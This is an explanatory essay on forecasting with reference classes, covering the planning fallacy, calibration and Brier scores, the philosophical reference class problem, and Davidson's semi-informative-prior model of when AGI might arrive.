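# Choosing Reference Classes for Transformative AI, and Forecasting Without Feedback

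## What is a reference class, and what is being forecast?

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to inform a forecast of it. For example, an insurer pricing a policy for a 19-year-old driver looks up how often 19-year-old drivers crash. An outcome's base rate is how often it occurred in the class. A forecaster who relies on that record without modelling the details of the new case is taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means forecasting from those details, such as the driver's habits.

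Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters who want a base rate for it have to take one from something else, and they have tried ambitious research programmes, earlier accelerations in economic growth, technologies such as electricity, and the rise of dominant species. Some critics think none of these is similar enough to be useful. Because the outcome may be decades away, forecasters also get little chance to find out how good their forecasts are.

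The outside view grew out of research on why people misjudge their own plans, and British transport officials now use it routinely. Their practice illustrates what the method needs to work.

### The planning fallacy

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, said that about 40% of such teams never finished, and that those he could recall finishing had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team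 slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but it was never used.

Fox knew all this when he wrote down his first estimate, but he hadn't connected it with his own project. The story proves less than its fame suggests, because Fox was working from memory and Kahneman himself calls the outside view's accuracy here a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. Kahneman defends the method on the more general grounds that a properly chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far off.

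Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, had already described the "planning fallacy", the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of late ones. Part of their explanation is that small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance apiece leave a 40% chance of at least one. Planners thinking about a particular building rarely combine the risks this way, whereas the completion dates of past buildings already reflect whatever went wrong.

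Knowing about the problem doesn't prevent it, since Buehler et al. (1994) found that people are fairly pessimistic about their predictions in general but still optimistic when they forecast the task in front of them. In one of these experiments, psychology students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had predicted (reported in Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, 2009).

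### Correcting a cost estimate

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, turned the outside view into a procedure for public works. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives it three steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough that the projects are truly comparable with the new one.
2. Establish from their records how the outcomes were distributed.
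3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The reference class for British road schemes contained 172 completed roads. About half had overrun their estimates by more than 15%, and one in five by more than 32%. If engineers estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million, the promoter should budget £115 million if it accepts an even chance of overspending, or £132 million to cut that chance to one in five. The engineers' knowledge of the soil and the contractors affects the £100 million estimate but not the percentage added to it.

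Kahneman and Tversky's older version leaves more room for the inside view. An expert makes an intuitive estimate, and an analyst then pulls it towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between predictions of this kind and what happened. It is 0 if the predictions were worthless and 1 if they were perfect. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If ρ were 0, the editor's estimate would have no effect and the forecast would be 4,000. Using the formula therefore requires the outcomes of similar cases and some idea of how good such predictions usually are.

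In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure for forecasting from a reference class. The evidence since then is favourable, though thin in places. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) cites studies of a hydropower dam, of 420 buildings in Turkey and of two small samples of British offshore wind farms, all of which favoured reference-class forecasts. The firm is hardly neutral, since its database grew out of Flyvbjerg's own. The British government accepts the method. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) recommends adding 46% to the estimated cost of a road at the first outline, falling to 20% by the full business case, when planners know more about the scheme.

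The 2020 update also gives a sense of how many cases it takes to learn about bad outcomes. Oxford Global Projects had data on 977 roads from around the world, while Flyvbjerg had 172, most of them British. The median overrun rose only from 15% to 16%, but the overrun that one road in five exceeded rose from 32% to 47%. Among the 202 British roads in the new data, one in five exceeded 37%. A British promoter could defend using either 47% or 37%, and which class is correct can't be determined from the statistics alone.

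Kahneman and Tversky conceded a deeper limitation: their procedure will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything yet observed. They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones. Missing the exceptions to avoid those false alarms is sensible for a ministry that funds roads every year, but harder to accept for someone asking whether a single exceptional event is about to happen.

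### When, how much, and how badly

Even for bridges, past results for one outcome can be a poor guide to another. Among the bridges and tunnels in the 2020 data, the median cost overrun was 20%, while the median delay was only 4%.

Discussions of AI often treat three forecasts as one: when a capability arrives, how large its economic effects are, and whether it ends in catastrophe. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. A system able to do most office work might arrive and then spread slowly, because it is expensive or because law and habit hinder its adoption. Growth could surge without a catastrophe, and a catastrophe could come from a system that never earned much money. The candidate reference classes also inform different forecasts. The time that ambitious research programmes took to reach their goals bears on the date of arrival but not on growth. Past growth accelerations bear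 on the economic effects. The fate of species that met a more capable competitor bears on whether there will be a catastrophe, if it is relevant at all, but not on when.

A forecast date also depends on what is being forecast. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect, while "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is defined by an ability, roughly that of doing nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Writers who start from the effect tend to switch to an ability when they need to forecast a date. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, defines transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", but his forecast is mainly about systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The claim that such systems would transform society is a separate one, and a growth economist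 might well dispute it.

AGI has no agreed threshold either. Tom Davidson, who published a model of AGI's arrival in 2021 while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy, meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records, uses a different test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

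- In every mainly non-physical occupation it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

A product that did 92% of the tasks in every such job superbly, at triple the cost of a person, would count as AGI under the panel's definition but not under Davidson's. The reverse is true of a cheap, fully capable system that a laboratory keeps to itself. A footnote to the panel's results describes the threshold differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. The panellists actually forecast whether more than half of them would come to agree that AGI exists.

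The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not the even chance that the median date might suggest. The chance by 2039 is about 20%, since experts put a quarter of the conditional probability before then.

The panel also forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, using the writer Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% probability to the top two levels, whose examples are agriculture and the rise of humans. They therefore seem to consider change on the scale of agriculture by 2040 more likely than AGI by 2039, though the comparison is loose because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. Perhaps many panellists think AI can transform society without meeting the AGI definition, or perhaps they never checked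 one answer against the other. Either way, the two forecasts are not interchangeable.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for their other probabilities. Most people are poorly calibrated. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky surveyed, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained some true value, such as the population of a country. The true value typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. Weather forecasters, who learn the next day how they did, were an exception.

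The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades individual forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Take three forecasts about a bridge:

| Forecast | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% that it opens by June | It opened in May (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
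| 70% that it stays within budget | It overran (0) | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 20% that a strike stops work | No strike (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average penalty is 0.18, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the budget forecast, but that miss is no evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts are wrong three times in ten. Distinguishing a calibrated forecaster from a poorly calibrated one takes dozens of resolved questions (questions whose outcomes are known).

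Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A second forecaster identifies the half of days on which rain is possible, and forecasts 60% on those days and zero on the rest. If it rains at those rates, this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.12, because the forecasts distinguish between the two kinds of days.

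### What road planners have and AI forecasters lack

Individual transport planners do not get quick feedback. Large projects commonly take 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that the executive in charge often makes such a decision only once in a career. But planners can learn from other people's finished projects. The 977 roads in the 2020 data span 1954 to 2019, so a planner can correct an estimate on the day the engineers produce it, without waiting for the new road to open.

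A forecaster of transformative AI has no finished case to draw on, and the forecast horizon, the wait between making a forecast and learning the outcome, may be decades. The other input to Kahneman and Tversky's formula, a measure of how well predictions match outcomes, is also missing because the outcomes have not occurred. Karnofsky contrasts this with election forecasting, where FiveThirtyEight had hundreds of polls and a model of how well polls had predicted earlier elections. He still makes forecasts, arguing that one can sometimes see an unfamiliar future coming by following some underlying quantity, as a few people did in January 2020 when they extrapolated COVID-19 case counts before there was any sense of a global emergency. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on inside-view knowledge of which quantity matters and what happens when it gets high enough.

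In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky listed the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia among their examples of problems with little or no relevant record. The date of AGI is a similar question. They wrote that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data on outcomes, and suggested changing the question to one that has a reference class. For example, the development costs of new products in different industries have little in common, but one can still compare the percentages by which the products exceed their budgets. Similarly, there are no past cases of AGI to show how long it usually takes, but a forecaster can ask how long ambitious research goals usually take, and must then defend the comparison.

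## Why is there no single correct reference class?

Every case belongs to many classes, and an outcome that is common in one may be rare in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated it with an invented patient, John Smith, who is English and has consumption (tuberculosis). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten consumptives. These statistics can both be true, but they point to opposite decisions about whether Smith should go. Venn thought that anyone who had to decide would go by the state of Smith's lungs, which probably matters more to his health than his birthplace. That is sensible, but it relies on medical knowledge that neither statistic contains. Data on English consumptives in Madeira would be far better, but nobody in Venn's example has any.

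The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave reference classes their name in 1949, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well when one class contains the other. An insurer with good records on 19-year-old drivers has little reason to price a 19-year-old's policy using figures for all drivers. The advice doesn't help Smith, because neither of his groups contains the other.

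Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a similar puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended, but only ten paid. Ten of the crowd were former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% judging by the scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. These figures imply that Alfred paid, although Roth and Tolbert treat the question as open. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a former scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is. If 50 people had paid, the figures would not determine whether he did.

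Many philosophers have followed Reichenbach in thinking that we can't infer anything when two reference classes conflict and there are no statistics for their overlap. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019) argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible in such cases. But the argument applies to people who have accurate frequencies for both classes, and a forecaster with three or four historical cases doesn't have these.

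Philosophers have usually regarded this as a problem for frequentists, who define an event's probability as its frequency in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the main rival interpretations have the same problem. The classical interpretation defines probability as the share of equally possible outcomes that favour the event, which depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. The propensity interpretation defines it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce the event, which depends on which features count as part of the set-up. Subjectivists define it as a person's degree of belief. Those who permit any beliefs that are consistent with one another avoid the problem, but Hájek objects that they can't explain why anyone should act on such probabilities.

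Hájek's answer is that every probability is conditional. Smith has one chance of recovering given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and he has no unconditional chance beyond these. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which of the two Smith should act on. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues, in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, that a doctor who calls a patient's probability a degree of belief, instead of a physical tendency in the patient, still has to work out which facts ought to constrain that belief. So does a forecaster who says that a 10% chance of AGI is only a personal credence.

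### How much weight should the broad class get?

An insurer could narrow the class of 19-year-old drivers to those who drive the same car, live on the same street and share a birthday, but the class would soon contain only one driver and no records of anyone else. Venn advised widening the class until adding more cases would lose more in resemblance than it gained in numbers, but he didn't say how to weigh one against the other.

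Suppose that 5% of experimental drugs for some disease reach patients. A new drug works in an unusual way, and one of the four earlier drugs that worked the same way reached patients. The broad class gives 5% and the narrow class gives 25%. The four cases are worth using, but they are weak evidence, because even if the true rate for such drugs were 5%, at least one of the four would reach patients about 19% of the time.

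A common compromise is to treat the broad class as if it were a certain number of extra observations of the narrow one. If it is worth 20 observations, a 5% rate amounts to one success in 20. Adding the real cases gives (1 + 1) / (20 + 4), or about 8%. With a weight of *w* observations, the formula is:

pooled estimate = (0.05 × *w* + 1) / (*w* + 4)

| Weight on the broad class (*w*) | Pooled estimate |
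|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 20 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 5.8% |

The weight should depend on how much success rates differ between types of drug, not on the number of drugs in the broad class. Records of ten thousand more drugs would make the 5% more exact without showing how far drugs of this unusual type depart from the average. An analyst with good records on 50 types of drug could measure this variation and choose a small weight if it is large. Forecasters with only one broad rate and four cases can't measure it, so one can choose a weight of 4 and another 100, and their estimates will differ by a factor of more than two although they agree on every fact.

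The weight plays a similar role to ρ in Kahneman and Tversky's formula, but an editor could at least estimate ρ by comparing past sales predictions with actual sales.

### Growth or evolution?

The best-known dispute over comparisons for AI dates from 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how abruptly machine intelligence would change the world. Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and of industry, each of which led to much faster economic growth. The gains spread widely, and no single inventor or workshop came to control the world. Yudkowsky thought a better guide was the evolution of human intelligence, in which fairly modest changes to a primate brain gave one species abilities that no other animal came close to. He thought an AI that could improve its own design might similarly put the project that built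 it far ahead of everyone else.

Neither class is large enough for statistics. Hanson's has two or three members, depending on whether the appearance of humans counts, and Yudkowsky's has one. The choice between them also depends on the disputed question of how AI will develop. Someone who pictures AI as an input that thousands of competing firms will buy and copy will find the growth comparison natural, while someone who pictures a single system redesigning itself will find the comparison with brains natural. Deciding between them requires knowing whether a leading project could keep its improvements to itself, which depends on the details of AI. People familiar with such arguments call them "reference class tennis" because each side can always answer the other's class with one of its own.

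David Manheim, a superforecaster (someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments), thinks there is no single correct reference class because choosing one always presupposes a model of the world. In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim (2020) tries to forecast how long the North Korean dictator Kim Jong Un will live. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators might be a better class than relatives, and dictators of small nuclear powers might be better still. But when Manheim narrows the class to those who know that Libya's Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and was later killed, Kim is the only member. A demographer would choose North Korean men and a political scientist would choose one of the classes of dictators, because they have different ideas about what will kill Kim.

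Manheim also guesses which classes Hanson and Yudkowsky would use to predict AI's impact over a decade. His guess for Yudkowsky resembles the evolutionary comparison. For Hanson, he suggests technologies hailed as game-changing before they had attracted much investment, a class very different from farming and industry. He adds that a dozen AI researchers would supply at least another dozen classes.

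### What people mean by "the outside view"

Calling a comparison "the outside view" makes it sound better tested than it may be. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists things that people discussing AI have called the outside view. They include forecasting from a reference class, extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, averaging several methods, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive appears both on this list and on Kokotajlo's list of things people call the inside view.

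Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. The research in favour of outside views concerns reference classes, so someone who adjusts a forecast by gut feeling and calls the result an outside view is claiming support that the research doesn't provide. Kokotajlo proposed dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead. In his terms, an "analogy" resembles a reference class but has fewer, less similar cases. He credits Yudkowsky with pointing out that people sometimes pass off analogies as reference classes. By that standard, Hanson's and Yudkowsky's comparisons are both analogies.

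Some readers thought the ban went too far. One replied that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that asking what a speaker means would be enough. Another agreed that the term had made Hanson's argument from farming and industry seem stronger than it was, but still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning based on patterns and reasoning based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder proposal very sensible but stood by the ban. The milder proposal seems enough, since asking which cases someone has in mind, and how many there are, exposes a weak comparison as well as a ban does.

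### Fixing, averaging and explaining

Describing reference classes in plain language doesn't stop people from choosing one that gives the answer they want, and lawyers have an obvious motive to do so. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) notes that in disputes over toxic exposure, property values and drug smuggling, each side can manipulate the statistics by reclassifying people or things if no principle favours one category over another.

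One safeguard is to choose the reference class before seeing the case. British transport officials do this by publishing a percentage for all road schemes, which a promoter can't renegotiate for a favourite bypass. This prevents cheating, but an honestly chosen class may still be a bad one. It is also late to apply this safeguard to AI, because most people who argue about the growth and evolution comparisons already know which conclusion each one favours.

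Manheim prefers to consult several reference classes and models. This keeps a forecaster from relying entirely on one bad comparison, but an average depends on how the forecaster counts the classes. Suppose one class gives a 2% chance and another gives 30%, for an average of 16%. If somebody splits the second class into two similar ones that each give 30%, the average rises to about 21% without any new evidence. Unequal weights could correct for this, but somebody has to choose them. One of Manheim's readers pointed out that the number of possible classes has no clear limit, and that the ones that come to mind reflect a forecaster's past experience.

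Manheim replied that forecasters should start from an understanding of causes rather than from weights, though weights were better than nothing. His example was Tesla's share price, which stood at $1,800 in August 2020 after spending 90% of the previous year between $200 and $1,000. Tesla's past prices were useless as a reference class, and so were other carmakers' share prices. But if share prices move roughly at random from their current level, forecasters should look up how much similar shares fluctuate, and the exact choice of shares matters less.

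This is good advice where people agree on the causes. Venn used the same kind of reasoning when he preferred to go by Smith's lungs. Roth and Tolbert caution that a causal theory also needs checking against data, and that two theories may predict the data equally well. Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a causal story, but they disagreed about the causes.

### Testing classes on company sales

When many cases have finished, a forecaster can test a reference class on cases whose outcomes weren't used to make the forecast. For example, investment analysts often compare a company with others in its industry. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) tested whether this is a good choice of class in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, using records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019.

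For each firm and year, the researchers assembled a class of similar firms from earlier records and used the distribution of those firms' later growth as the forecast. They then found where the firm's actual growth fell in that distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a tenth of firms should land in the bottom tenth of their forecast distributions, half below the median, and so on. The researchers measured the gap between the expected and actual shares of firms at nine such points.

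In *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, Theising (2024) repeated the test with more elaborate classes and added the simplest possible class, every firm on record in the preceding years. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, where smaller is better. Operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of sales.

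| Firms in the class | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Similar change in operating margin | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| All firms | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Similar sales (11 size bands fixed in advance) | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Same industry (63 broad groups) | 0.73 | 1.58 |
| Same industry (250 narrow groups) | 1.04 | 2.07 |

The class that analysts usually use did worst, and defining the industry more narrowly made it worse still. The size bands, which two analysts at Credit Suisse had drawn up without testing, did slightly worse than using every firm. The best class was based on the change in a firm's profit margin over six or seven years, which few people would have guessed. When Theising combined several characteristics, the gap shrank by a further 38–71%, depending on the forecast horizon. The best combinations included any firm that resembled the target in at least one characteristic, rather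 than only firms that resembled it in all of them.

Theising takes the last result as support for the outside view, arguing that loosely similar cases predict better than a narrow focus on what makes a case unique. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the test measures only calibration, and even a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every morning can be well calibrated. The class of all firms gives the same forecast for a fast-growing software company as for a failing department store, and the test hardly penalises it for that. Theising acknowledges this limitation and explains that he couldn't use scores that also reward more informative forecasts because of gaps in the records. He also tried 67,420 combinations of characteristics and methods for each forecast horizon. Every forecast used only earlier data, but he identified the best combinations after seeing all the results,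 so some of their advantage may be luck.

A reference class with an excellent record can still mislead about an unusual member, as Amazon shows. At the end of 2018, analysts expected Amazon's sales to grow by between 14% and 23% in the next year. Theising and colleagues built a class for Amazon in which only about 23% of firms had grown faster than the lowest forecast and 12% faster than the highest, so they suggested that the analysts should have good reasons for such optimism. Amazon's sales then grew by about 20%. One success doesn't show that the analysts' method is reliable, but they evidently knew something about Amazon that wasn't reflected in its profit margins.

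### Many cases or one

With enough cases, data can settle even a stubborn disagreement about classes. Suppose a hospital has two models of which patients will soon return, and both match the overall return rates for men, for women, for the old and for every other group that anyone has checked. They still disagree about many individuals. Roth and Tolbert describe what to do:

1. Collect the patients to whom the first model gives a clearly higher chance than the second, and separately those to whom it gives a clearly lower one.
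2. Take whichever group is larger and count how many of its patients returned. The two models' average forecasts for this group are far apart, so at least one of them must be wrong.
3. Correct that model for this group, which lowers its Brier score, and start again.

Brier scores can't fall below zero, so the process eventually ends with two models that rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 patients would be enough to bring two reasonably good models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients.

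The procedure doesn't reveal any one patient's true chance of returning, and Roth and Tolbert say that the problem remains for single cases. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about a single event, so there is no group of similar events in which to count outcomes. A forecaster could leave out the industrial revolution and check whether the arrival of farming would have predicted it, but that is only one test of a class with two or three members. Forecasters can run more tests on technologies whose histories are complete, and learn which kinds of class tend to predict well. Applying that lesson to AI still requires judging that AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.

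## What does the record of ambitious research say about when AGI arrives?

AI researchers have been trying to build AGI since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. They haven't finished, but many other ambitious research projects have, and forecasters can learn from how long those took. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most detailed attempt to forecast AGI from that record. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one short update a year. Each update gives the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would be reasonable for this person.

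### Laplace's rule

The model grew out of a puzzle about the sunrise. Suppose someone knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past three days. How confident should this person be that it will rise tomorrow? Three sunrises hardly justify certainty. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before any evidence comes in, all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. His rule follows from those assumptions:

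chance of success next time = (successes so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2)

After three sunrises, the rule gives a 4/5 probability of another. It works as though the observer had seen one success and one failure before the record began. Davidson calls these "virtual" observations.

Applying the rule to AGI means treating each year of research as a trial. By the end of 2020 researchers had failed 64 times, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

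Davidson works through this calculation to reject it. At Dartmouth, before any trials, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Nobody who knows how research goes would believe that. The same mistake affects the 20% because, under the rule, the only evidence that AGI is hard is the run of failures since 1956. People had good reason to think AGI would be hard before anyone tried to build it, and including that reason lowers the estimate for 2036 as well.

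The rule's forecast also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Shortening a trial from a year to a month raises the chance of success in the first decade from 91% to 99%, and lengthening it to two years lowers the chance to 83%.

People often guess that something will last about as long again as it already has, without noticing that they are using a version of Laplace's rule. That would be a poor guess for a building that has stood for a month, which is Davidson's example, because most buildings last much longer.

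### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes or takes for granted:

- **The first-trial probability** is the chance that the first unit of research effort produces AGI. Laplace's rule sets it at 50%. Davidson's preferred figure is 1/300, for a unit of one year.
- **The number of virtual successes** controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. With fewer virtual successes, it falls faster.
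- **The start time** is the date from which failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- **The trial definition** is the unit of effort, which can be a year, an amount of research or an amount of computing power.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next m trials makes nearly everything cancel, as it did above, and leaves a simple formula:

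chance of success in the next m trials = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%. Changing the first-trial probability from 50% to 1/300 therefore cuts the estimate for 2036 by almost four-fifths. Starting from 1/300 also implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research and an even chance within the first 299, which someone could at least have defended in 1956.

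The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of work then fail to produce AGI. With 0.1 virtual successes, the yearly chance drops to 1/600, which Davidson considers a wild overreaction to a fairly unsurprising run of failures. With ten, it drops only to 1/105. Davidson favours a number between 0.5 and 1. Using 0.5 lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%.

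The start time also matters little, within reason. Starting in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, gives 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since the earliest civilisations, reduces the estimate to 0.22%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by an estimate of its technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 modern ones, and the estimate rises to 3.1%.

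The first-trial probability makes the biggest difference. At 1/100 the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9%, and at 1/1000 it is 1.5%.

### Redoing the sum at the end of 2026

AGI in Davidson's sense has still not arrived. There have now been 70 failures and ten years remain until the end of 2036, so the formula gives a probability of 10/379, or 2.6%, that it arrives by then.

Most of the fall from 4.2% comes from the shorter window, because the chance for the next single year has hardly changed, from 1/364 to 1/370. Strangely, nothing pushes the estimate up. AI systems improved enormously between 2020 and 2026, but the person in isolation hears only that six more years passed without AGI. The year 2026, when AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, therefore counts against AGI exactly as much as 1974 does.

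Davidson deliberately left this information out because the model is a starting point, which a forecaster then adjusts using evidence about AI itself. In 2021 Davidson expected the adjustment to lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems of the time were far from AGI.

### Counting researchers and computing power

The updates do include two measures of effort, and using them instead of calendar years raises the estimate.

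In the first alternative, a trial is a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done, measured in researcher-years. Davidson set the first-trial probability for this unit by comparing AI with ordinary research. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson reasons that if AI research had grown at that pace, the calendar-year estimate should stand. But the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over the two decades to 2019. At that rate, a year of AI research includes about two and a half times as many trials as a year of research in an ordinary field.

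The formula still works if each year counts as two and a half years. The 64 years of failure become about 159 and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/498, or 8%. The estimate doubles rather than rising two and a half times because faster growth adds to the past failures as well as the future opportunities. Repeating the calculation at the end of 2026, with growth unchanged, gives a 5% chance of AGI by 2036.

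In the second alternative, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. In 2020 that system was the language model GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumed that five doublings of computing power were equivalent to one doubling of research. He based this on a study of image recognition, in which better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computing power, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. On this basis, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

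Davidson also tried anchoring the estimate to biology. One version assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. Another puts the even chance at the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over evolution, which is about 10¹⁷ times greater. Yet the second version gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036, 17% compared with 12%. The first version implies that AGI had about an even chance of arriving by 2020, so its failure to arrive lowers the estimate significantly. The second starts counting failures only when training runs pass a threshold that they had recently reached, so it includes few of them. The choice of start time matters a good deal here, though it hardly mattered for calendar years.

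Davidson averaged these approaches with one more and got a central estimate of 15% for computing power, nearly four times the calendar-year figure. The person in isolation would have good reason to prefer these measures, since they reflect how hard people are trying, but they don't reflect what the effort has achieved. A decade of rapid spending that produced nothing useful would affect the estimate in the same way as one that produced GPT-3 and its successors.

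### Four reference classes

The first-trial probability of 1/300 comes from the record of other research. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson uses four reference classes to narrow it down. The table shows the first-trial probabilities each class supports and the probabilities of AGI by 2036 that the formula gives, counting each calendar year from 1956 as a trial and assuming one virtual success.

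| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as of end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of end of 2026 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Above 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Below 5.6%, or below 2.6% | Weakly informative |
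| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Below 4.8% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | 4.0% | Least informative |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant because building AGI is a central aim of a well-funded field, and lists 11 successes from areas such as medicine, transport and energy, which took a median of 75 years. The list is a poor guide to how often fields succeed because it omits the ones that failed. Davidson tries to correct for this in the cautious estimate, which assumes a 25% chance of success within a century, while the optimistic one assumes 50% within 50 years. The size of the correction is a guess because nobody has counted the failures.

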